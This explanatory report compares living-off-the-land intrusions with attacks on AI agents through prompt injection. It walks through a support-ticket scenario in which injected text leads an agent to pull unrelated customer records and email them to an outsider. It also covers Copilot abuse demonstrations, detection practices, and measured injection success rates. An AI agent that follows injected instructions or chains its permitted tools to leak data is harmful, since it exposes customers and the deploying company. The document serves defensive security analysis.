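# Living-off-the-land attacks as a precedent for the misuse of AI agents' tools

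## Living off the land, and how an AI agent chains its tools

Living off the land (LOTL) is a way of attacking computer systems with legitimate programs that the victim already has and trusts, instead of malware. For example, Windows comes with PowerShell, a command-line program that administrators use to manage many machines. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password can manage those machines too, and leaves traces much like the administrator's. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) published a guide to LOTL with nine other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies reported that state-sponsored groups from China and Russia had used LOTL to break into critical infrastructure and keep their access.

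AI agents may have created a second version of the problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, reading each result before the next step. A company might connect one to its support tickets, customer database and email. An attacker who gets the agent to follow their instructions can use all three without installing anything, and leaves a record only of actions the company had permitted. Defenders have dealt with LOTL under that name for more than a decade, and how much their experience can guide the defense of agents depends on how similar the two problems are.

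### Where the term came from

Symantec's *Living off the Land*, a white paper with data from 2019, describes such attacks as decades old, especially on Unix, where administrators do most of their work with small command-line programs. Campbell and Graeber (2013) introduced the phrase to security in *Living Off the Land*, a talk given on 28 September at DerbyCon, a hacker conference in the United States. Both had worked for red teams, which governments and companies employ to test their own systems by attacking them. They warned that antivirus software and application whitelisting (now more often called allowlisting), which permits only named programs to run, were "all looking for your tools", so the easiest way to hide was to bring none. They claimed that Microsoft's own programs were enough to record keystrokes, take screenshots and move on to other machines. They made an exception for PowerSploit,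 a collection of PowerShell scripts for attackers, so even in this founding example the intruder supplied the instructions that the victim's programs ran.

According to the abstract of DerbyCon's *Owning Computers Without Shell Access* (2013), antivirus companies were getting better at recognising the code penetration testers used to take remote control of a machine. The industry usually responded by disguising the code better, but the talk proposed running native Windows commands with a valid login instead. DerbyCon's *Living Off the Land 2* (2016), a follow-up to Campbell and Graeber's talk, described thriving on "mostly the tools present in a target environment" to stay hidden. It recommended that defenders do the same, because their security products leave traces that an intruder can look for.

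By then the practice had spread well beyond testers. *Living off the land and fileless attack techniques* (Wueest and Anand, 2017), also written for Symantec, gave two main reasons. Traditional security products scan files on the disk, so attackers who create fewer new files leave them less to scan. Wider use of protections against software exploits had also made reliable exploits slower to find and more expensive to use, so many attackers went back to phishing emails and other social engineering. Some logged in with a stolen or guessed password. Using the same tools as other groups also makes attackers harder to identify.

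Volunteers then began to catalogue the programs. LOLBAS's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)* is the main list for Windows. Its maintainers credit Campbell and Graeber with the phrase "living off the land". They also record that Philip Goh proposed the word LOLBin in a Twitter discussion, and that 69% of voters in an online poll favoured it. LOLBin is short for "living off the land binary" (a binary is a compiled program file). GTFOBins is a similar list of Unix programs that a user can use to get round local security restrictions on a badly configured machine.

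### What counts as a LOLBin

The lists did not settle the meaning of the term. In 2021 Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues found no consensus on it in *Survivalism*, a study of how often Windows malware relies on such programs. LOLBAS includes only files that carry Microsoft's signature and have an unexpected extra function useful to an attacker. It leaves out intended uses, except for ways to bypass application whitelisting. Wueest and Anand require the software to have been there beforehand, so an intruder who downloads a password-stealing tool is not living off the land by their definition. CISA starts with native tools and adds that intruders use remote-management software from other vendors in similar ways.

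Barr-Smith and colleagues define a LOLBin by its role in an attack. It is any binary "with a recognised legitimate use" that an attacker employs, either to do something malicious directly or to assist a sequence of actions with a malicious outcome.

This definition suits a comparison with agents better than the others because it covers programs that do exactly what their makers intended. Barr-Smith and colleagues point out that many LOTL techniques use programs in this way, and an agent's tools nearly always work as intended too. A database tool returns records and a mail tool sends mail. Either can do damage without a hidden function, so there would be no reason to list them under the LOLBAS criteria.

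The definition also covers programs whose own step in an attack is harmless. Symantec gives the example of Astaroth, malware that steals information. The victim opened a shortcut file from a spam email. One Windows program then fetched two scripts in turn, a second program downloaded an encoded file, a third decoded it and a fourth loaded the result. Downloading and decoding files are ordinary operations. Symantec concludes that a single run of a system tool may not be enough to classify it as malicious or benign, but that the "context and execution sequence" can help. For instance, whether listing the programs running on a computer is harmless depends on what the person does with the list.

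Barr-Smith and colleagues wrote about program files on Windows. An agent's tool may be only a connection to a web service, and they did not extend their definition to cover such tools. Doing so is not far-fetched, since CISA's guide already applies the term LOTL to cloud systems as well as to Windows, Linux and macOS.

### How an agent works

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all six of which co-wrote the LOTL guide, issued guidance on AI agents. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes them as systems that reason, plan and act with limited human intervention. For repetitive tasks, the agencies advised organisations to also consider other solutions, which may carry less risk.

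A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, often called the harness, carries out the actions. The harness gives the model the company's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that includes the tool's arguments. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model gives an answer with no tool call in it or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

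A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Nobody has to write the chain in advance, because the model picks each call after reading the last result. Agents can therefore handle tasks whose steps are hard to foresee, but this also means the company that deploys an agent can't list beforehand every chain it will produce.

The harness attaches a credential called a token to each tool call. The token is a string of characters that a customer database, for example, accepts as proof of authority. A token that a user or company grants so that the agent can act on their behalf is a delegated token. Its scope might allow the agent to read customer records but not delete them. The database checks that each call is within the token's scope, but it cannot check why the agent is requesting the records or who prompted the request.

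That gap matters because of how the model gets its instructions. The company's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email, web page or document that the agent opens all reach the model as text. Developers label each part and train models to give priority to the company's and the user's words, but a model can still mistake a sentence on a web page for an instruction. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data but that the model follows as an instruction. The attacker needs no password or account on the victim's systems, only a place to leave text that the agent will later read. Once the model follows that text, the agent is prompt-injected and uses its own permitted tools on the attacker's instructions.

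### One theft, carried out twice

Suppose someone wants to steal a company's customer records and first tries a LOTL intrusion. The steps would resemble those Microsoft reported for Volt Typhoon, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group typed commands by hand to collect data, packed the data into an archive to remove it, and used stolen but valid credentials to keep its access.

1. The intruder logs in with an administrator's stolen password.
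2. They look around with the system's own programs, to learn which machines are on the network, which accounts exist and where the shared folders are.
3. They collect files from the customer folder and pack them into an archive, with a compression program that was already on the machine.
4. They send the archive to an outside storage account, with a file-transfer program that the company itself uses.

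The other thief uses a customer-support agent. The agent's tools let it read tickets, query the customer database and send messages, and its token authorizes all three.

1. The agent reads a new ticket. An attacker has submitted it through the public support form, and part of its text is a prompt injection.
2. The agent looks up the ticket's sender in the customer database, as it does for every ticket, and the result shows how the database arranges its records.
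3. It queries the database again, this time for the records of customers who have nothing to do with the ticket.
4. It sends a message containing those records to an address that the ticket supplied.

Administrators routinely log in, list machines, make archives and copy them off site, and support agents look up customers and write to people outside the company. Someone who saw only step 4 of either list would have little to object to. The theft lies in how the steps connect. The data gathered in step 3 leaves the company in step 4, and in the agent's case a stranger requested that data in the step 1 ticket.

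Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, gives a simplified account from its incident work in which a link of this kind raised an alert. A security team had written a rule to detect when someone ran certain small, ordinary system tools one right after another. The alert came from a computer in the finance department at 2.13 in the morning, and the team could make sense of it because it had a baseline, a record of what normally runs on that machine. More alerts followed within minutes, including one for a well-known password-stealing program, so even this intruder was not living off the land in Wueest and Anand's strict sense.

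The two lists match least closely at the beginning. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has already broken a rule, and an odd hour or location may expose the login, whereas an agent that reads a ticket is doing its job. The agent may also have almost nothing to do in step 2, because the harness describes every tool to the model before the attacker's text arrives, while an intruder on an unfamiliar network has to find out what is there.

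The remaining parts pair off as follows.

| Part | LOTL intrusion | Prompt-injected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Means | A program already on the machine | A tool that the company connected to the agent |
| Reason to trust it | The maker's signature on the program | The permission to call the tool |
| Authority | An administrator's account | A delegated token |
| Operator | A person at a keyboard | The model |
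| Record | The process log | The tool-call log |

Neither a program's signature nor an agent's permission shows whether a particular use is legitimate. As Barr-Smith and colleagues explain, a signature under Authenticode, Microsoft's scheme for signing programs, proves that nobody has altered the file since it was compiled. It doesn't show who is running the file or why. CISA warns that such attributes can mislead defenders into thinking that a program is safe for anyone to use, and its red teams often find LOLBins open to ordinary users. Similarly, an agent's token can show that it may query a database, but not whether a particular query serves the company.

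Anyone who can use an account or a token gets the authority that comes with it. Symantec, which makes security software, notes that such software has to accept commands from a domain administrator, the account with control over a whole Windows network. The software can therefore do little to stop an intruder who takes over that account from uninstalling it. An agent's token can be much less powerful, since the people who set up the agent choose its scope, though they may choose carelessly.

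A process log records which programs ran on a computer, when, and under which account. CISA found that many organisations leave logging at its default settings, which often omit the detail needed to tell an intruder's commands from an administrator's. An agent's harness can keep an equivalent record, the tool-call log, which lists each call with its arguments and result. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends that organisations also log the prompts and responses of their language models, along with user IDs, times and session data. Unlike a process log, such a log would include the text that came before an action, such as the ticket in the example.

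The row for the operator, meaning whoever or whatever chooses the commands, is the hardest to carry over from the intrusion to the agent. In the intrusion the operator is the attacker, but in the agent it is the model, which the victim deployed and which was following the company's instructions until it opened the ticket. The attacker influences the model through text and cannot be sure that it will comply. People disagree about the value of the LOTL precedent largely because they disagree about whether this difference is a detail or changes the problem.

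### Four cases that are easy to confuse

In discussions of AI, "living off the land" can refer to any of four situations, each involving a language model and trusted tools.

In Case 1, an attacker uses their own AI agent to carry out a LOTL intrusion. The model does what a person would otherwise do at the keyboard, and the victim need not use AI. Oesch and colleagues cite AutoAttacker, a research system that automated 14 kinds of attack human intruders carry out by hand after a break-in. The defender still sees familiar programs in the process log, though the attack may move faster.

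In case 2, an intruder who has already reached a machine uses an AI tool installed there as a LOLBin. Oesch and colleagues call this "living off the LLM" in their paper's title. They demonstrated it with a script that had the language model on the victim's own computer write the harmful code on the spot.

Case 3 is the prompt-injected agent, as in the support-ticket example. The attacker has no foothold on the victim's systems except the agent itself.

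In case 4, an agent causes harm by chaining its tools, with no attacker involved. An agent told to clear a backlog of tickets might delete records that the company needed, or send one customer's details to another because it mixed up two accounts. Defenses that filter out hostile text or catch attackers would not help here.

The comparison centres on case 3, in which an outsider with hostile aims works through tools, permissions and an identity that all belong to the victim, as in a LOTL intrusion, and can try another route when the defender blocks one. Case 1 is itself LOTL, so whatever defenders know about LOTL applies to it directly. Case 2 adds a new and unusually versatile program to the lists of LOLBins. Case 4 has a chain of tools but no adversary, so a defence that limits which tools an agent may combine could help, while one that looks for signs of an attacker would find none.

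The cases are not always easy to separate. An intruder in case 2 may find an installed agent with its own tokens and, by giving it instructions, do most of what the attacker does in case 3. An investigator who has the list of tool calls but not the text the agent read may be unable to tell case 3 from case 4.

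## The view that defences against trusted-tool abuse carry over to agents

Several security companies treat a prompt-injected agent as the newest trusted tool for attackers to misuse. In their view, security teams already know roughly how to look for such an agent, because they have spent over a decade looking for intruders who abuse PowerShell.

The argument rests on two conditions that LOTL and agent misuse share. A company can't easily block a tool that its daily work depends on, and misuse of that tool leaves much the same traces as proper use. LOTL defenders responded by putting less effort into recognising bad files and more into studying behaviour. They asked which account ran a program, when, on which machine and after which other programs. *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a paper about language models built into web browsers, argues that defenders must look for signs in behaviour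 instead of signatures (stored patterns of known malware) because the tools have both good and bad uses. A defender can ask the same questions about an agent's database query.

Some features of agents should make a defender's job easier. An intruder can often write the same command in several ways, and CISA reports that state-sponsored groups do this to avoid matching defenders' stored patterns. An agent's tool calls come in one agreed format with named arguments, which leaves less room for disguise, although an attacker can still hide things inside an argument. Intruders also erase or alter logs on machines they control, but the harness writes an agent's log, and a support agent needs no tool that could reach it. The company that deploys an agent also has a complete list of its tools, while few administrators have one for a Windows network.

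### Who makes the comparison

On 8 August 2024, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, Michael Bargury gave a talk called "Living off Microsoft Copilot", about the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* describes him as a former senior security architect at Microsoft who later co-founded Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. He and three colleagues released a tool called LOLCopilot, which according to Zenity's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) worked with the default settings of any organisation that used Copilot. In Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury explains that the tool lets an attacker live off the land of Office 365. For example, it can find a victim's closest colleagues and write each of them a phishing email in the victim's own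 style. The Stack used the phrase the same week in *Jailbreaking LLMs and abusing Copilot to “live off the land” of M365*.

This appears to be the earliest public use of the comparison for an AI assistant. The talk mixed two of the four cases described earlier. Three of its demonstrations were "post-compromise", meaning the attacker already controlled an employee's account and used Copilot as a LOLBin (case 2). In three others, the attacker steered Copilot from outside, for example to send its user to a phishing website (case 3).

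By June 2025 security vendors were comparing attacks like the one in the support-ticket example to living off the land. PointGuard AI made the comparison when writing about research on "living off AI" by Cato Networks, a network security vendor. In that research, a malicious prompt in a support ticket could make an agent take unintended actions through legitimate interfaces. Etay Maor, Cato's vice president of threat intelligence, made the argument at more length in SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI*, calling the attacks "a natural continuation of the tradecraft we've all been defending against". He advised treating agents as privileged users and protecting them as strictly as a high-risk service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person.

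Others settled on "living off the agent". Intellyx's *Living off the agent* (2026), an article written for the vendor Straiker, contrasts agents with the first AI chat applications, when an analyst only had to watch the traffic between employees' computers and one central service. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, took a similar position in a May 2026 whitepaper. The Alliance states that it used AI to help produce the paper and that nobody has officially reviewed it, so this report cites it only as a statement of the position. The terminology still varies. BlackFog (2026), another vendor, uses "living off the AI" for malware that passes its messages through an AI assistant the company trusts, which involves no misuse of an agent's permissions.

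Zeki Turedi, the field chief technology officer for Europe at the security company CrowdStrike, argued in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* that agents could do more harm than PowerShell. Companies give agents the full privileges of a human user, he said, and an agent can in theory reach every part of an organisation's technology, while PowerShell's reach is limited. But he still recommends the familiar defence of collecting data on logins, computers and applications and looking at it together.

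Nearly all of these people have a commercial interest in this view. CrowdStrike is best known for endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a computer and alerts on suspicious behaviour. Zenity and Straiker sell protection for agents. A company that sells behaviour monitoring benefits if customers believe that agents need the same kind of monitoring. The argument may still be right, but agreement among several vendors adds little support for it. Its strength depends on how well the older methods fit agents.

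### Why defenders miss LOTL

The guide that CISA and its partner agencies published in February 2024 is a good source for checking whether these defences carry over to agents, because the agencies had no product to promote and were frank about failure. They drew on investigations of real intrusions and on their own red teams. CISA's red teams frequently used publicly known LOTL techniques, which defenders rarely detected. Some of these tests showed how an attacker could take over a whole Windows domain with little or no investment in tools. The agencies were writing about system tools, so anyone who applies their findings to agents has to work out the parallels.

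They found four main weaknesses, one of which is the default logging described earlier. Some software vendors also charge extra for fuller logs, and a customer who doesn't pay may be unable to detect certain attacks. A company that rents an agent from a vendor could have the same problem, since it sees only what the vendor chooses to record.

Some defenders rely on EDR that nobody has tuned to their network. EDR vendors may assume that LOLBins are safe, or administrators may ask for settings that let their own tools through. Defenders also depend on lists of known bad file names and internet addresses, which attackers can easily change. EDR may record less of an attack that uses an agent's tools. If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, its tool calls start no programs on the customer's computers, so the EDR there has nothing to record. Aviatrix, a cloud-security company, points out that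 an agent's actions each run under an approved identity and can therefore evade controls designed to catch foreign code.

The agencies also found security staff working apart from the IT staff who run the systems. The security staff didn't know how administrators normally work, so they couldn't build a baseline. In large organisations an investigation could take several months, while the intruder gained more access. Agents might make this problem worse, because a sales or customer-support department can set one up, and the people who know what it is supposed to do may never have spoken to the security team.

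The last weakness is blanket permission for administrative tools. CISA's red teams found overly broad exceptions for PsExec, a tool for running programs on other machines, that had been made because administrators used it regularly. Maor describes much the same habit with agents, which may get access to whole file systems or a search of all a company's data when their task needs far less.

Fixing these weaknesses helps, but the agencies acknowledged that organisations with better practices still found it hard to tell malicious LOTL activity from legitimate work. The agencies also said that automated systems such as vulnerability scanners often perform highly privileged, suspicious-looking actions, which overwhelm analysts unless someone categorises them properly. A busy agent would add many more such actions, which may make this problem worse.

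### The five detection practices, applied to agents

The agencies recommended five detection practices, along with hardening measures that restrict what can run. They considered none of these foolproof and expected them to work best in combination.

The defences begin with logging. Organisations should keep detailed logs in a central place, separate from the systems being watched, where nobody can alter past entries. For an agent, this means recording every tool call. Aviatrix proposes logging each call the way EDR logs the start of a program, with the session, agent, tool, arguments, identity, time and source of the instruction. Maor's list adds the prompts, the destinations and the volume of data. A harness can record nearly all of this except the source of the instruction, because it can list the texts the model had read before a call but can't determine which of them the model was following.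 In the support-ticket theft, an analyst could make a good guess at the source from the log, but the harness couldn't fill in that field by itself.

Baselines take more work to carry over to agents. The agencies advise recording which tools administrators use, which commands they run, when they are active and which machines they deal with. If a LOLBin only ever runs under one user or with one set of arguments, any other use is worth checking. An agent's baseline would be a profile of its usual tools, arguments, destinations and data volumes. A support agent's mail tool, for instance, should nearly always write to a known customer.

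The agencies say a baseline should also include the order of events. Logging on to a computer typically starts the same series of applications, and a different series at another time of day may be suspicious, especially if applications are calling each other. Order matters even more for agents, as the support-ticket theft showed. Aviatrix suggests flagging sessions in which an agent reads data in one area and then writes or sends in another. However, a support agent does this with every ticket, when it looks up a customer in the database and replies by email. A useful rule would check whether the records belong to the person who receives the message. For that, the defender needs the full results of each call as well as its arguments, which means storing the customers' data a second time.

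The agencies treat automated accounts separately from people's. They want each automated account's activity to be "predictably bounded" by time of day, by the machines it connects from and to, and by the user accounts it can affect. These accounts attract attackers because they often have more privileges than they need and don't use multi-factor authentication. An agent with its own account could have similar bounds. The support agent might connect only to the ticket system, the customer database and the mail service, and open only the records of customers with a current ticket. Limits on time of day would help less, because customers write at all hours.

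How tight the bounds can be depends on the agent's job. Unlike a network scanner, which repeats a routine, an agent chooses its steps for each task. An agent that uses an employee's delegated token may have legitimate reasons to access almost anything the employee can. To set any bounds, the defender needs a list of what each agent should be able to reach and an identity for the agent separate from its user's.

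Once logs and baselines exist, the agencies recommend software that continually compares them, including machine-learning systems that look for irregular patterns. In cloud systems, they tell defenders to watch for unusual access to stored files and irregular calls to APIs, the interfaces through which programs request services from each other. This advice applies to agents almost unchanged, because many of their tools are APIs. Maor's article in SecurityWeek proposes alerts for unusual tool chaining, bulk retrieval outside working hours, an agent's first access to a sensitive data store and calls to unapproved domains. A newly deployed agent doesn't have enough history for the software to detect unusual behaviour.

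The agencies' advice to monitor important configuration files for unauthorised changes also has a close match for agents. Aviatrix recommends computing a hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does) of each tool's description and raising an alert if the hash changes after approval.

Another of Aviatrix's checks has no obvious counterpart in the LOTL guide. It compares an agent's actions with the request that started the session. An agent asked to summarise a web page, for example, shouldn't open a private key file. A process log doesn't record why a command was run, while an agent's log can include the user's request. This is perhaps the best reason to expect detection to work better for agents than it did for system tools. The check works less well for broad requests, such as "deal with this ticket", where reading customer records and sending messages are both part of the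 task.

The agencies next recommend reducing alert noise so that analysts have a manageable number of alerts to investigate. They advise defenders to allow fewer administrative tools, avoid rules that match nearly everything, and consider what each machine and user is for. They note that an ordinary office worker never opens a command prompt. For agents, this would mean giving each one a short list of tools and writing separate rules for each role. A message to an outsider is routine for a support agent, but should raise an alert if it comes from an agent that only summarises internal documents. Defenders would need a record of each agent's purpose and of how earlier alerts turned out.

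Rules that raise few false alarms can still miss a lot, though. Aviatrix gives a sample rule that raises an alert when an agent uses a destructive tool, nobody has confirmed the action and the session didn't start with a trusted person. It should produce few false alarms, but it wouldn't detect the theft of the customer records, because looking up a record and sending a message aren't destructive.

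The last defence on the list is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that profiles each account from several sources of data to catch insiders and stolen accounts that other tools miss. Turedi's advice to join up data on logins, computers and applications amounts to UEBA for agents. Evoke Security's *Living-Off-the-Agent* likewise advises defenders to connect the events of a whole session, which requires a single identifier that follows the task from the user's request through each tool call and into the logs of the database and the mail service.

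UEBA also has to attribute behaviour to the right person or agent. Turedi says it is hard to tell from login data whether a person or an agent acting for that person is using the network. ITPro cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of respondents couldn't accurately distinguish agents' activity from people's. If an employee and their agent share an account, the software will blend two quite different patterns into one profile, and departures from either become harder to detect.

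### How MITRE and OWASP classify the two problems

Two widely used sets of frameworks give some idea of how closely security specialists connect LOTL with the misuse of agents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems, and ATLAS, a counterpart for AI systems.

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue divides LOTL among several techniques. In *System Binary Proxy Execution*, an attacker gets a signed or otherwise trusted program to run malicious content, to get past defences that check processes or signatures. A separate technique, for command and scripting interpreters, covers PowerShell. MITRE uses LOTL terms to describe how Volt Typhoon worked with native tools and LOLBins.

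MITRE's *System Binary Proxy Execution* (2024), a version of the technique for industrial systems, is closer to the situation of an agent's tools. MITRE gives the example of a server program that can already send commands to electrical substations. An attacker who controls the program may not need custom malware, because sending those commands is its normal function.

In MITRE's ATLAS, the central entry is *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which adversaries with access to an agent use its tools to gain privileges, retrieve sensitive data or run their own instructions. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* matches the last step of the support-ticket theft, in which the agent sends data to the attacker as part of a "seemingly legitimate action" such as an email. Other entries cover finding out which tools an agent has (*Tool Definitions*) and using them to delete data (*Data Destruction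 via AI Agent Tool Invocation*).

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers a different technique, in which the attacker alters the tool itself, for instance by changing its description or where it sends its output. The hash check that Aviatrix recommends is aimed at this technique. It won't catch a prompt injection that makes an agent misuse an unaltered tool.

These definitions describe the misuse of an agent's tools without classing it as LOTL. MITRE connects its ATLAS and ATT&CK catalogues at a more general level. Its ATLAS data from July 2026 links an attacker's aims at particular stages to the matching ATT&CK entries, and still illustrates the "execution" stage with a PowerShell script. The connection to defences is less developed. MITRE's third catalogue, D3FEND, relates attack techniques to countermeasures through the things that both involve, such as files and network traffic. The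 D3FEND pages for tool poisoning, tool definitions and data destruction list none of these things yet and ask for contributions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks of AI agents. According to Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, the first is "Agent Goal Hijack" and the second, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* summarises ASI02 as agents using legitimate tools in unsafe or unintended ways. In Aviatrix's paraphrase, this risk arises when tools have more privilege than the task needs, when their descriptions contain ambiguous or poisoned instructions, or when several tools together do something that none was authorised to do alone. The support-ticket theft would probably count as both Agent Goal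 Hijack and Tool Misuse and Exploitation, because a hijacked goal led to misused tools.

Aviatrix explicitly compares ASI02 to LOTL in its commentary, describing "living off the agent" as an attack in which the adversary brings no payload and relies on the agent's own tools. It also matches ASI02 to ATLAS techniques, but labels the mapping illustrative, not official. One of the three patterns it describes under ASI02 needs no attacker, only an agent with too much permission and an ambiguous instruction (case 4). ASI02 therefore includes failures that the LOTL precedent doesn't cover, because that precedent assumes an attacker.

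### Two assumptions behind the view

The older practices work on agents only if misuse shows up in the logs. Bargury's talk gave an early warning that it might not. The abstract for a September session of the same name, OWASP's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), claimed that an attacker could use Copilot to get data out "without generating logs". Another Zenity demonstration concerned reading sensitive content without leaving a trace. Both claims come from a company that sells monitoring for such systems, and they concern one product as it was in 2024. A vendor can usually fix such a gap by recording more, as the agencies ask software makers in general to do.

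More complete logs would still leave some cases unclear. A support agent may send a customer's file to a new email address because a colleague asked it to, or because a stranger wrote the request into a ticket. A defender would have to read the text that came before the tool call and judge whether the person who made the request had the right to make it.

Normal use also has to be regular enough to serve as a baseline. A support agent that handles thousands of similar tickets with three tools may well be regular enough, and its baseline could be tighter than any human administrator's. A general assistant that works for one employee, with access to everything the employee can open, might do something new every day. The company can also change an agent's normal behaviour by replacing the model or adding a tool. The agencies tell defenders to maintain their baselines continuously, and for an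 agent that could mean partly rebuilding the baseline after each update, with weaker detection until there is enough new history.

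## The view that an instruction-following operator changes the problem

Logs, baselines and alerts help a defender find an intruder among legitimate users. Other security specialists think defenders need to look for something different when an agent is prompt-injected, because there is no intruder. In a LOTL attack a hostile person uses legitimate tools, whereas in the support-ticket theft the company's own model used them after a stranger's text misled it. Defenders therefore need to know who made a request, as well as whether the account is behaving as usual.

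People who hold this view prefer other precedents, such as the confused deputy problem, a 1980s puzzle about program permissions, and the kill chain, a staged model that analysts use for malware. They also mention SQL injection, an old attack on websites, but mainly to warn against the comparison.

### An attacker without an account

A defender may detect a LOTL intruder at login, but an attacker who uses prompt injection never has to log in. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's AI system will score. Recruiters expect CVs from strangers, so the CV's arrival raises no alert, and the defender has to treat every source of text the agent reads as a possible way in.

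The attack also takes little effort to repeat. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned web page or document can affect every user whose application retrieves it. A living-off-the-land intruder has to work through each victim's network separately.

After a LOTL intrusion, the victim can reset the stolen password and close the intruder's sessions. A prompt-injected agent uses its own token from its usual server. Replacing the token achieves little, because the agent will receive the new one and may read the injected instructions again. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help either, because the agent is authorised to have access, so defenders can detect the problem only from the agent's behaviour.

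### The confused deputy

Programs that misuse their own authority on someone else's behalf are much older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

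The customer in this story supplied only a file name, and the compiler worked as written. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It could write some files because the customer had the right to, and others because Tymshare had given it a right of its own, and it had no way to specify which right it was using for a particular file. The support-ticket theft has the same structure, since the stranger who wrote the ticket supplies a request and an address, and the company's token supplies the authority.

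This precedent suggests that defenders should focus on permissions rather than monitoring. Hardy considers having the compiler check the file names it receives, but finds a fault in each version. A ban on its own directory might block legitimate requests, and a ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then let the compiler choose explicitly between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers a capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer with no capability for the billing file would have none to pass to the compiler. Some recent agent designs try to tie authority to the requester in a similar way.

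The compiler had one advantage over an agent, though, because it received the customer's file name as a separate item. Its programmers therefore knew which part of the input came from the customer, whereas a model gets everything as one run of text.

### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a box on a web page, and a badly written website passes it to the database as part of a command. Prompt injection was named after this attack in 2022, and in both attacks a system treats data as an instruction. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text.

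David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that no such remedy exists for language models. A database handles commands and data differently, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Labels and training make an attack harder, but neither enforces a boundary between commands and data. He therefore calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed, but that a company using a model can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

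This means a company should assume that an attacker may at some point be able to use every tool the agent has. If the company can't accept the worst that could follow, the task may be a poor use of a language model. David C also advises against relying on filters that block known malicious phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, much as LOTL intruders rewrite their commands.

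He still recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers will probably need several tries to get an injection right, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. His advice is close to the LOTL guide's, though he puts more weight on conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do.

David C compares today's rush to add AI to software with the early web. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. He argues that prompt injection may never disappear entirely because of how models work. Attack success rates depend on the model, so a company can't estimate them from his argument.

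### How often models follow injected instructions

A system tool such as PowerShell runs whatever an authorised user types, but a model can refuse instructions an attacker has injected, by ignoring them or by telling the user about them. This gives defenders of agents a barrier that defenders against living-off-the-land attacks never had, and a company can choose a model partly for its resistance. The barrier is unreliable, however, and how much it helps depends on both the model and the attacker's persistence.

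The largest public test was a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The competitors controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, they generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

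Competitors could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Few real attackers know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But despite the low rates, Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all of them. Successes accumulated at a steady rate as people made more attempts. Several model developers helped design and sponsor the competition, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

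Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers newer models but uses a much weaker attack. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with ten other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It put one fixed message, written to look as if it came from the user, in a tool's output and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Each model was tested in 949 runs on one set of tasks and 560 on another. Reflection then repeated the runs with a short policy in the agent's standing instructions, which told it to treat tool output as data and take instructions only from the user. The results for six of the models differ widely.

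| Model | First task set, no policy | First task set, with policy | Second task set, no policy | Second task set, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
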